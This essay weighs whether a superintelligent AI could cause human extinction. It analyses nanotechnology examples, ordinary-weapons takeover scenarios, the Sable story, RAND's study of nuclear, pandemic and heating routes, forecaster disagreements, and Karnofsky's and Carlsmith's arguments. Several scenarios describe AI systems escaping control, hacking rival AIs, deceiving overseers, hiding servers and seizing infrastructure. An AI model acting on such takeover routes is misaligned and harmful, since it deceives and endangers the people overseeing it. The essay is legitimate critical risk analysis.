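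Epoch AI suggests that researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI systems and their equipment, and then estimate how long the work would take. It knew of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Nobody seems to have done the same for nanotechnology, so people who cite it as a lower bound do not yet have such an estimate to support them.

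### Changing the example

Kokotajlo thought that titotal's findings were "very little evidence" against the idea that superintelligences could invent nanotechnology. He found it unsurprising that an amateur's first guess about how to build it had failed. People in the 19th century couldn't have guessed how most 20th-century inventions would work, but some could have predicted heavier-than-air flight.

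In a November 2023 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that hold a diamond together. He explained that "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond structures atom by atom. He didn't say in that comment that he had become less confident. Critics of the new phrase pointed out that living things are already full of covalent bonds.

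Some readers thought that replacing a failed example with a new one should make a warning less credible. A commenter on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* imagined a woman who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode and sink it. When an expert tells her the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She may be right, but the other passengers should trust her a little less. Someone else objected that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one answer to people who asked how a saboteur could sink the ship. The first commenter replied that if the saboteur's ten most plausible plans all turned out to be impossible, the passengers would surely worry less, so the failure of one plan should reassure them slightly.

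Yudkowsky has general reasons for his view of superintelligence, so he can consistently give up an example and remain almost as confident. But he also wrote that the lower bounds from nanotechnology were sufficient to carry the point. If an example is used to establish the method premise, doubts about it should weaken the support for that premise. Defenders may replace a doubtful example with a better one if they argue separately that the new one is feasible and accept that they have lost whatever support the old one gave.

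The new example also has to be capable of the same things as the original. A commenter called Muireall pointed out that the supposed advantage of diamond-like machines was that they would be stiff enough to place each atom precisely. Machines made of softer materials would work more like living cells, in which each step succeeds only some of the time and much of the machinery exists to correct failures. These machines may be easier to build, but the earlier calculations of what diamond-like machines could do wouldn't apply to them.

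Another commenter thought that heavily engineered bacteria would be enough to kill everyone, without any diamond. In a later discussion, a defender of the nanotechnology example rejected the similar idea of using pandemics, because a disease wouldn't stop an AI from depending on people. The AI would still need another way to run the world afterwards, which the nanotechnology provides in the original example.

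### Ordinary weapons

A scenario can be useful without establishing as much as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is meant to. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Bostrom's 2014 book and an earlier paper by Yudkowsky both argue that a fast leap in intelligence is possible, and both describe hypothetical scenarios in which an AI quickly gains a dominant position over humanity. A hypothetical scenario can help readers see how the parts of an argument fit together even if some of its technology would never work. It becomes a lower bound only when someone claims that an AI really could carry it out.

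*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) tries to provide a lower bound without any "magical" technologies. The post responds to sceptics who found it inconceivable that a computer program could end the human race. It argues that the usual answers about nanotechnology are probably wrong, because modest improvements in drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots would be enough. On this account, the danger comes from an AI good enough at strategy to use many ordinary weapons together.

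The post's title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme while showing technicians false readings. In the post's scenario, an AI company comes to rely on an AI adviser that it doesn't understand. The adviser keeps supplying the company with inventions and secretly takes control of rival companies' AI systems, by hacking them or making a deal with them. It then offers the world useful robots. Within a few years, the major powers are using these robots throughout their economies and armies, and people see only what the AI shows them. By then, the author writes, there are probably many ways to kill everyone. He considers automating the economy the hard part, because without it, killing everyone would leave the AI with factories that nobody can run.

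He compares this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which required a few large advantages but no magic. He also says that humans have killed 80% of chimpanzees in about a century, mostly through hunting, disease and deforestation, even though killing them is illegal.

Both comparisons support his claim that a much more capable side can win by ordinary means, but they are weaker evidence for extinction. Many of the people the Spanish conquered in Mexico survived, and a fifth of the chimpanzees have survived too. One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* thought the AI in the scenario wouldn't have an overwhelming motive to kill everyone, since individuals could do little to resist it.

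This argument supports the method premise better than Yudkowsky's does, though. The premise concerns what an AI could do once it is in control. If a superintelligence ran the world's farms, factories and armies, it would be hard to find a physical reason why it couldn't kill nearly everyone, and it wouldn't need new science to do so.

The AI in the story needs robot factories, armed drones and laboratories. One commenter argued that if people kept control of those, the AI could never get to the last step, so governments should regulate dangerous equipment and needn't worry about intelligence as such. An obvious reply is that an AI might persuade or trick people into handing over the equipment, as it does in the story. The commenter anticipated this and answered that it doesn't follow just from the existence of a very intelligent AI. It would need a separate argument, which would be about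 premise 4.

### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In the second part of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story that mixes ordinary weapons with technology that doesn't exist yet. Scott Alexander summarised it in a 2025 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and noted their suitable caveats that the story is only an example and that nobody can know what would really happen.

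A company creates an AI called Sable, which gets much smarter when it runs on more chips. It escapes the company's control, steals money and computing power, and recruits people who think of it as their boyfriend. It could release a disease that kills everyone, but its data centres would soon stop working, so it releases one that makes people seriously ill later on. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and they use AI throughout the economy to replace sick workers. Sable eventually works out how to make itself smarter without changing its goals, and it becomes superintelligent. By then it has either enough robots to keep the power on or nanotechnology, whichever came first. It may kill people directly, or its industry may grow until the waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable.

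The disease in this story makes people depend on AI but doesn't cause the extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several options for the killing itself, including robots as an alternative to nanotechnology. If molecular nanotechnology were proved impossible, the plot would hardly change, whereas the example in *AGI Ruin* would no longer work. Readers sceptical about nanotechnology therefore have less reason to reject the book's story, though they may still wonder about its other technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expected this, and a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses whether they are imagining "impossible sci-fi technology".

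Alexander recommended the book but disliked the story, which he thought read like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He mainly objected to Sable's sudden jump in ability when it gets more chips. He wasn't aware of any existing technique like it and felt the authors had invented one that happened to produce the kind of fast takeover they already expected. He also thought every new twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounded crazy.

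He preferred AI 2027, which he had worked on and so couldn't judge neutrally. In that scenario, companies and governments gradually hand control to AI systems because it makes economic sense. His criticism was mostly about how Sable takes control, and he raised no particular objection to how it kills everyone at the end. The invented technique that makes Sable suddenly more capable bears on premises 1 and 4, so a reader could share all his doubts about it and still accept premise 6.

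### Easier to believe and easier to stop

A modest method is easier to believe in than an exotic one, but people also know more about how to defend against it. The three examples place the difficulty in different parts of the argument:

| Example | What the AI has to invent | What it needs to control first | When people might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology in *AGI Ruin* | Machines that nobody is close to building | Very little | While it is developing the machines |
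| Ordinary weapons | Little that is new | Much of the economy and the armed forces | As they automate factories and armies |
| The story of Sable | Better versions of itself, then robots or nanotechnology | More and more of the world's computing power | Before it escapes, or by refusing it more computers |

If Yudkowsky's machines existed and worked as he describes, everyone would die at once, so any defence would have to come earlier. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping an attempt to develop the machines, if they looked. So people might be able to defend against even this exotic method, but they would have to know what to look for.

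The two kinds of example depend on different evidence, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI could develop nanotechnology before anyone stopped it, and a 90% chance that the machines would then kill everyone. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that an AI could get control of the world's factories and armies, and a 90% chance that it could then kill everyone with ordinary weapons. Each route has a 27% chance of working. A discovery in chemistry might reduce the chance for nanotechnology to almost nothing without affecting the other route. Rules that kept AI out of armies and weapons factories would reduce only the chance for the second route.

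People who defend the takeover argument sometimes use both kinds of example in the same discussion. When a critic doubts nanotechnology, they reply that drones and diseases would be enough. When a critic says that people could keep AI away from drones and laboratories, they reply that a superintelligence could invent something we can't foresee. Each reply may be right, but the first means conceding that the AI needs a lot of control before it can kill everyone, and the second is open to the original doubts about whether the AI could invent the technology in time. To use an example as a lower bound, they have to defend one complete route, including how the AI gets whatever the route requires.

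For ordinary weapons, the weakest assumption is that people would let AI run their factories and armies. Alexander doesn't find this hard to imagine. He says Yudkowsky and Soares began writing about AI when critics insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. He now expects investors to compete to build automated factories, so he thinks an AI may not need hacking or a disease to get hold of them.

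## Whether the claim that some method would work can be tested

Defenders of the takeover argument can answer doubts about one method by switching to another. Critics object that if defenders respond to every refuted method by saying the AI would find another way, no evidence could count against the claim that some method would work.

### The charge

One working example would prove the premise that some method would work, but failures can't disprove it unless they cover every possibility. The same is true of the claim that some drug would cure a certain cancer, which is a reasonable thing to believe. But researchers could prove the cancer claim by curing patients, whereas a full demonstration of the method premise would kill everyone, including anyone who could observe the result.

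The premise is therefore inherently hard to test. The critics go further and say that no finding would lower its defenders' confidence, which may be true of some defenders and not others.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* divides the usual case for AI risk into three claims: people will build very capable AI systems, those systems will compete with us for resources, and they will win, so humanity will go extinct. The author expected to find a lot of writing about the third claim but found little. Writers tended to assert it, pointing to nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion. The author suspects that Vingean uncertainty is partly responsible, since anyone who takes it as an axiom that an AI will always find a way to win has no reason to study specific methods.

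AI 2027 and the story of Sable have since filled some of this gap, but Nintil's objection to the axiom still matters. Yudkowsky's air conditioner baffles someone from the distant past because it relies on physics that person doesn't know. We know the laws of physics fairly well, so Nintil thinks it very unlikely that there are big regularities an AI could exploit in ways we'd never expect. If that's right, we could foresee most of the high-level steps an AI would take, such as hacking, bribery, impersonation and eventually building robots, even if the reasoning behind its plans was alien to us.

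This is a good reason to reject the idea that a superintelligence could do anything, but a weaker reason to think we know its options, because knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean knowing everything they allow. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. He describes it as an entirely new phenomenon that had been hidden within existing ideas about computation.

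Internet of Bugs makes the charge much more harshly in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*. The essay claims that no experiment or evidence could affect the predictions of people who warn about superintelligence, and that they want us to take those predictions seriously "because we can't prove those predictions can't happen". It calls this an appeal to ignorance, the mistake of treating a lack of disproof as proof.

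The charge is fair against anyone who argues that AI will probably kill us all because nobody can show that it won't, but not against someone who says only that this remains possible. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the essay's own argument that no AI could plan around humanity's response to an attack because that response would be chaotic. If that argument succeeded, it would be strong evidence against the premise that some method would work, so the premise would be testable after all.

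One of the essay's complaints is that the AI 2027 team has moved its dates back. But forecasters may change their dates in response to evidence, and these dates concern when premise 1 might come true, not whether premise 6 is true.

Other critics have asked for something they could test. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng asked people who worried about extinction to explain concretely how AI would cause it, and the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. A scenario would give critics a method to examine, which might satisfy Ng but not Cowen. A formal model would make the assumptions explicit and show how much the conclusion depends on each.

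### When a failed method should count

Probability theory limits how far anyone can ignore failures. Let M be the claim that some method would work, and let S be the event that a careful study finds a workable one. Then

P(M) = P(S) × P(M given S) + P(not S) × P(M given not S)

A person's confidence before the study has to equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Here is an example with invented numbers.

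1. A defender is 60% confident in M. She thinks the study has a 20% chance of finding a workable method, which would raise her confidence to 95%.
2. Success therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19, to the average.
3. The other 0.41 has to come from the 80% chance that the study finds nothing.
4. If it finds nothing, her confidence should be 0.41 divided by 0.8, or about 51%.

If she would count a success as support, her confidence has to fall by about nine points after a failure. It can stay the same only if a success wouldn't have raised it either.

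The answers to some questions would not change a person's estimate of the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example alongside the code for one of its studies. A forecaster called Eve puts the chance of disaster from AI at 3%, and would still put it at 3% if a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people before 2030. Asking whether such an attack will happen is therefore no use as a test of her view, though it might be a good test of someone else's.

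Someone whose confidence in the extinction conclusion doesn't change when examples of killing methods hold up or fail must be relying on something else, usually the general argument that much more capable agents find ways to get what they want. That argument can be tested without specifying a method, just as anyone can test the claim that Stockfish will win by playing against it, without predicting its moves. To test AI systems in a similar way, researchers could choose a harmless goal, ask experts to block every route they can think of, and count how often weaker and stronger systems reach the goal anyway. If stronger systems kept finding routes that the experts had missed, there would be evidence for the claim that "it would find another way", and if they didn't, people should become less confident in it.

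Tests like this would measure how good an AI is at finding methods, but they couldn't show that a method of killing everyone exists. Nielsen separates these questions by first imagining that he asks an all-knowing oracle whether there is a cheap and simple "recipe for ruin" that a bright teenager could use to destroy the world. The answer depends on the laws of physics and existing technology, not on AI. He then asks whether a superintelligence could discover the recipe.

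Even much narrower versions of the first question are hard to answer. Nielsen asked on Twitter what would happen if a single electron with an enormous amount of energy hit the Earth, and people with relevant expertise disagreed.

One argument against the existence of recipes for ruin is that they would already have arisen naturally. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* features a form of ice that turns any water it touches into more of itself. If that were possible, the oceans would presumably have frozen long ago. Nielsen replies that this is evidence that such a thing is unlikely to arise by chance, but very little evidence about whether somebody could design it.

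The method premise doesn't require a recipe for ruin, because a superintelligence that ran the world's factories could use an expensive and complicated method. But Nielsen finds that people's views about such recipes vary enormously and seem to influence their views about AI. To the extent that people accept or reject the method premise on intuition alone, the critics' objection has merit.

### Why nobody publishes a convincing recipe

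Nielsen quotes an AI investor who complained, "The doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks people should be glad of the vagueness. The most direct argument that extinction could happen would be a detailed path to it, and making the steps more convincing would also make them easier to carry out.

Nuclear weapons provide a similar case. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the leading American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After McPhee published Taylor's remarks, at least two people produced plausible designs, though as far as anyone knows nobody has built one. The designs made Taylor's claim more believable, but they also suggest that even a hint can lead people to search for the method.

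Nielsen describes two more obstacles. First, a strong enough warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. For example, biologists who had been working towards one hypothetical kind of organism published an account of its dangers in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Second, no path that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence, so such a path can't show what only a superintelligence would think of. It could still serve as a lower-bound example.

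The danger of publishing a recipe explains why we don't have a convincing one, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because someone with no recipe could give the same explanation. Nielsen himself says the obstacles would be there even if the worries about superintelligence were "total baloney".

Researchers can also test a claim without publishing a recipe. They can show dangerous work to a few trusted reviewers, or publish their conclusions without the details. They can also discuss a scenario in outline, as Nielsen does with a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design a disease. He considers the objections that the AI would refuse, that the disease might be biologically impossible, that the cult could find the information without AI, and that nobody wants to end the world. Several of his replies rely on facts that readers can check, such as the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a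 Japanese cult that tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. He thinks the best objection is that police, regulators and other institutions would stop the cult, perhaps with help from AI.

This kind of outline gives critics specific claims to attack. But it doesn't show that extinction would follow, and Nielsen acknowledges that much of his discussion is about disasters that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people.

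### Who has to prove what

People sometimes try to settle these arguments by asking who has the burden of proof. The answer depends on whether they are deciding what to believe or what to do.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that, among other things, nobody has ever built an AI with general intelligence, a technology that could kill everyone, or a supply chain so fully automated that it could keep going without people. (The commenter thinks nuclear war and engineered pandemics would probably leave survivors.) The commenter concluded that sceptics can simply appeal to history, whereas people who predict extinction have to explain why the future will be different.

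Another commenter agreed but didn't think this was much of an excuse. They said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument doesn't become more reliable just because the case is harder to make.

That's a sensible starting point for the whole takeover argument, whose conclusion would be a break with history. It is less helpful for premise 6, because humanity has never shared the planet with a superintelligence. Its long record of survival is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

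Whether to take a precaution depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be, how much the precaution would help and what it would cost, so the decision doesn't require proof from either side. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8.3 billion people means an average of 8.3 million deaths. A precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would save an average of 830,000 lives, which would justify a large expense even though extinction would be very unlikely without it.

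However, precautions need some evidence. Someone who can't say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion can't usefully do this calculation. If a bare possibility were enough, people would also have to guard against every other imaginable disaster, including those that only advanced AI could prevent.

Vermeer thinks it isn't absurd to say that AI could kill everyone, but he opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He writes that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. This is too strong, because someone could value the benefits highly and still want a shutdown if they thought the risk was high enough. He also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. These proposals are easier to accept because they would be useful even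 if AI never threatened to kill anyone, so the case for them doesn't depend on settling the method premise.

### RAND's test of three methods

Vermeer's article describes a direct attempt to test whether AI could kill everyone. He works at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and he did the research with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

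The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, which comes close to examining premise 6 on its own. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work wargaming, but Vermeer describes an analysis of how an AI might exploit three threats commonly regarded as existential.

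| Method | What the team concluded | Main difficulty for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would probably survive | Existing weapons can't reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | A possible route to extinction | Isolated communities would escape infection |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Could make the Earth uninhabitable | Producing gases on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

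The team expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even explosions over the areas with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless thought engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they infected. The AI would still have to deal with communities that cut themselves off, and it would have to do so after the pandemic had killed the people who maintained its computers. According to The Sociable, the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk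 but couldn't rule it out.

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that enough of them would leave people nowhere to live. They called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" and added that it was unclear what part AI would play in causing it.

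Of the three methods in RAND's study, only nuclear war clearly fell short of causing extinction, so the study doesn't show that all three fail. In Vermeer's own summary, killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely impossible.

The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis difficult to refute. The team found a physical process that would kill everyone but still called it only a potential falsification. A sceptic who demands a conclusive scenario can find something missing from any scenario, and a defender can always add another method, so each side needs to say in advance what would count against its view.

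The team also concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough

Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all of these, perhaps unintentionally.

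The authors recognised that examining methods one at a time could underestimate the danger. A capable attacker might combine them, so that one method killed people who had survived another. Even if an attack left enough people for the species to recover, the survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### From three methods to the rest

RAND chose threats that people already worry about, not a random sample of what a superintelligence might do. Problems with these methods are evidence against other methods if people have already identified the most promising ones, but much weaker evidence if people have only identified the most familiar ones.

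Experts can also be wrong about weapons that don't exist yet. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding, "I speak as an expert in explosives," though his expertise was in a different kind of explosive. RAND's judgement about nuclear weapons is more reliable than Leahy's because people have studied the effects of those weapons for decades, but it isn't evidence of how an unfamiliar technology would perform.

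The reason a method is difficult matters more. RAND's conclusion about nuclear war depends partly on how many warheads exist, and an AI that controlled industry could presumably build more. It also depends on people living all over the planet, which would be a problem for any method that has to reach them one place at a time. This dispersal is one of the main reasons for RAND's sceptical hypothesis, but the heating scenario in the same study avoids the problem because heating the atmosphere would affect people everywhere.

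The four requirements also apply to methods no one has imagined, since an AI that killed everyone with an unknown technology would still need electricity afterwards. However, an AI that had gained control slowly would probably meet most of these requirements already. It would control the factories, have robots to maintain its computers and have little need to deceive anyone. Premise 5 covers the remaining requirement, that the AI aims to cause extinction. RAND's results are therefore much better evidence about an AI that kills people to take over than about one that has already taken over.

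Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. For the heating scenario, the report's reason is that anyone producing the gases on the scale needed would have to hide it from other people. An AI that nobody could stop wouldn't have to hide anything, so this finding doesn't rule out extinction as a side effect of an AI's industry, which is what Soares describes.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It accuses them of trying to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than themselves. It adds that an AI could take control without killing everyone and then use any method, over any length of time.

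One commenter said the reply "could have done with a concrete example". Another argued that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, so the first step should have been to describe a strategy that RAND had missed.

The reply calls its own scenario speculative and says calculations would do little to prove or disprove it, which it describes as an "inherently frustrating property" of existential risk from AI. This nearly concedes the critics' charge, but I don't think RAND's results support so much pessimism about testing.

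Through calculation, the team found good reason to think that existing nuclear weapons wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, but also found a method that went against their hypothesis.

### Forecasters who couldn't agree

Another approach is to ask people who disagree about AI risk exactly what they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to do this in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. The eleven in the concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

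For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy less than 1% of its present size.

| Median answer or figure | Sceptics | Concerned group |
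|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

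The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since the researchers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

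The researchers identified four main reasons for the long-term disagreement. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about "whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI", which is essentially premise 6. The published summary doesn't show how much of the disagreement each reason accounts for.

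Some invented numbers show how much the method premise could matter. Suppose the sceptics give the first five premises a 2% chance of all being true and the method premise a 6% chance, for a combined chance of 0.12%. Suppose the concerned group gives them 25% and 80%, for a combined chance of 20%. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 80%, their estimate would rise about thirteenfold to 1.6%, still far below 20%. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 6%, their estimate would fall to 1.5%. Agreement about methods could therefore change either group's estimate a great deal without making the two groups agree on the conclusion.

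The groups also started with different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

The researchers later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). *Why They Disagree* similarly found from podcast interviews that people disagree about AI risk mainly because of their forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, not their moral values. That is mildly encouraging, because evidence can test a forecast more directly than a moral value.

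*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its safety, rather than because studying it makes people worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their estimate hardly changed.

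According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier, larger forecasting project found that superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This is a good reason to trust both groups' timelines less, but it is little evidence about whether killing everyone would be difficult. Newer estimates haven't settled that question either. The figure Hubinger gave in September 2026 covers the whole argument, so his probability for premise 6 can't be worked out from it.

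### What would change people's minds

Participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such demonstrations.

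For the median pair of participants, the researchers expected even the answer to this question to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems during tests are relevant to the question, but getting out of a test is easier than surviving a determined effort to shut an agent down.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment. Evidence about methods would therefore probably change the sceptics' views more than the concerned group's. This fits the defenders' claim that the methods they name are only illustrative.

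Both groups did respond to information about whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be reasonable if their peers are well informed, but it means a group can stay confident partly because nobody in it has changed their mind.

Progress in robotics would provide more direct evidence about premise 6. RAND's team thought an AI would need human help or generally capable robots to carry out the pandemic scenario, and something to keep its computers running afterwards. In a separate publication on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If robots could build and repair power stations and chip factories without people, one of the main obstacles to several methods would disappear. If robots still needed human help despite great progress in AI, sceptics would have a stronger case.

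How quickly AI makes scientific discoveries would also be evidence. Nielsen expects that in fields with very accurate theories, AI will make discoveries mostly by thinking. He expects experiments to remain a bottleneck where the answer depends on accidents of history, as in medicine, because nobody could work out from physics alone how the human body is built. If AI systems made major advances in biology with far fewer experiments than people need, that would suggest the bottleneck is less serious. If they ran into the same delays as human scientists, defenders should become less confident that a superintelligence could quickly invent a new way to kill everyone.

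People can also test defences without designing a weapon. Nintil argues that the odds of an AI winning a conflict with humanity aren't fixed, and that making the world more resilient might be easier than solving alignment. Governments could measure how quickly they detect an outbreak, or how long an isolated community can support itself. If defences kept working when increasingly capable AI systems looked for weaknesses in them, that would be evidence against many methods at once, including some that nobody had named. But an AI that already controlled the world could dismantle the defences first, so even excellent results would be much stronger evidence about the fast branch than the slow one.

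## Whether control over humanity already settles extinction

How much the takeover argument relies on a particular method of killing depends on whether any killing comes before or after the AI gains control. On the fast branch of Grace's argument, the AI kills people to gain control, while on the slow branch it gains control first and might kill them afterwards.

### Killing before control and killing after it

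An AI that kills to gain control has to prepare in secret and then strike almost everywhere at once, because anyone who survives may still command an army. Few methods could meet both conditions, so the details of the method matter a great deal.

The nanotechnology example in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is an extreme case because the AI has no army to fall back on if the tiny machines don't work. The machines both win the conflict and cause the extinction, so a reader who relied only on this example would have no reason to expect either outcome if the machines turned out to be impossible.

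An AI that kills to gain control needn't kill everyone, though. It only has to break organised resistance, and a few hundred people on a remote island can't offer much, so a method good enough to win could leave many survivors. Extinction follows only if the method reaches everyone, as Yudkowsky's machines do, or if the AI kills the survivors after it has won.

If the AI already has control, almost any method of killing might work, even a slow and clumsy one. An argument for extinction still needs an account of how the AI got control and a reason it would kill people who can no longer stop it. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains control before it kills people. The story of Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares published three years after *AGI Ruin*, mostly follows the same order.

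Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes something in between in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that we could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He doesn't think this requires superintelligence, because AI systems about as capable as skilled humans could win by numbers. His estimate adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra:

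1. Suppose that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations.
2. Running one copy of it takes 10^14 calculations per second.
3. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky expects the number of AI copies to keep growing, because the copies could earn money and rent more computers. But people could still attack or shut down the places that held most of the servers, so he thinks the AI systems would mostly behave well at first, just as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Meanwhile, they would look for a "headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's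 servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Once they were safe, they would build enough military power to beat everyone else.

Karnofsky's options for the AI systems include biological weapons, large numbers of robots, and taking over other people's equipment, and his argument doesn't depend on any one of them. It depends much more on the AI systems being able to get a headquarters, and on his assumption that AI systems around the world would coordinate with each other. His conclusion is also weaker than extinction, since people held in captivity would still be alive.

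### Carlsmith's argument ends with disempowerment

Carlsmith avoids the problem of killing everyone by leaving extinction out of his conclusion. His 2021 report asks whether all of the following will be true by 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy (65%).
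2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some systems that people deploy do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
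6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He doesn't treat the numbers as precise, and trying low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%.

He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Everyone could live to old age after such an event, so he doesn't have to show that an AI would have a reason to kill people or a workable way to kill them all. He could keep all six premises even if every possible attack would leave survivors.

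Carlsmith instead has to defend a judgement about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power. He gives this last premise a probability of 95%, even after considering the objection that the loss wouldn't be so bad if the AI systems that took power were conscious and happy, or if they turned out to want good things. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

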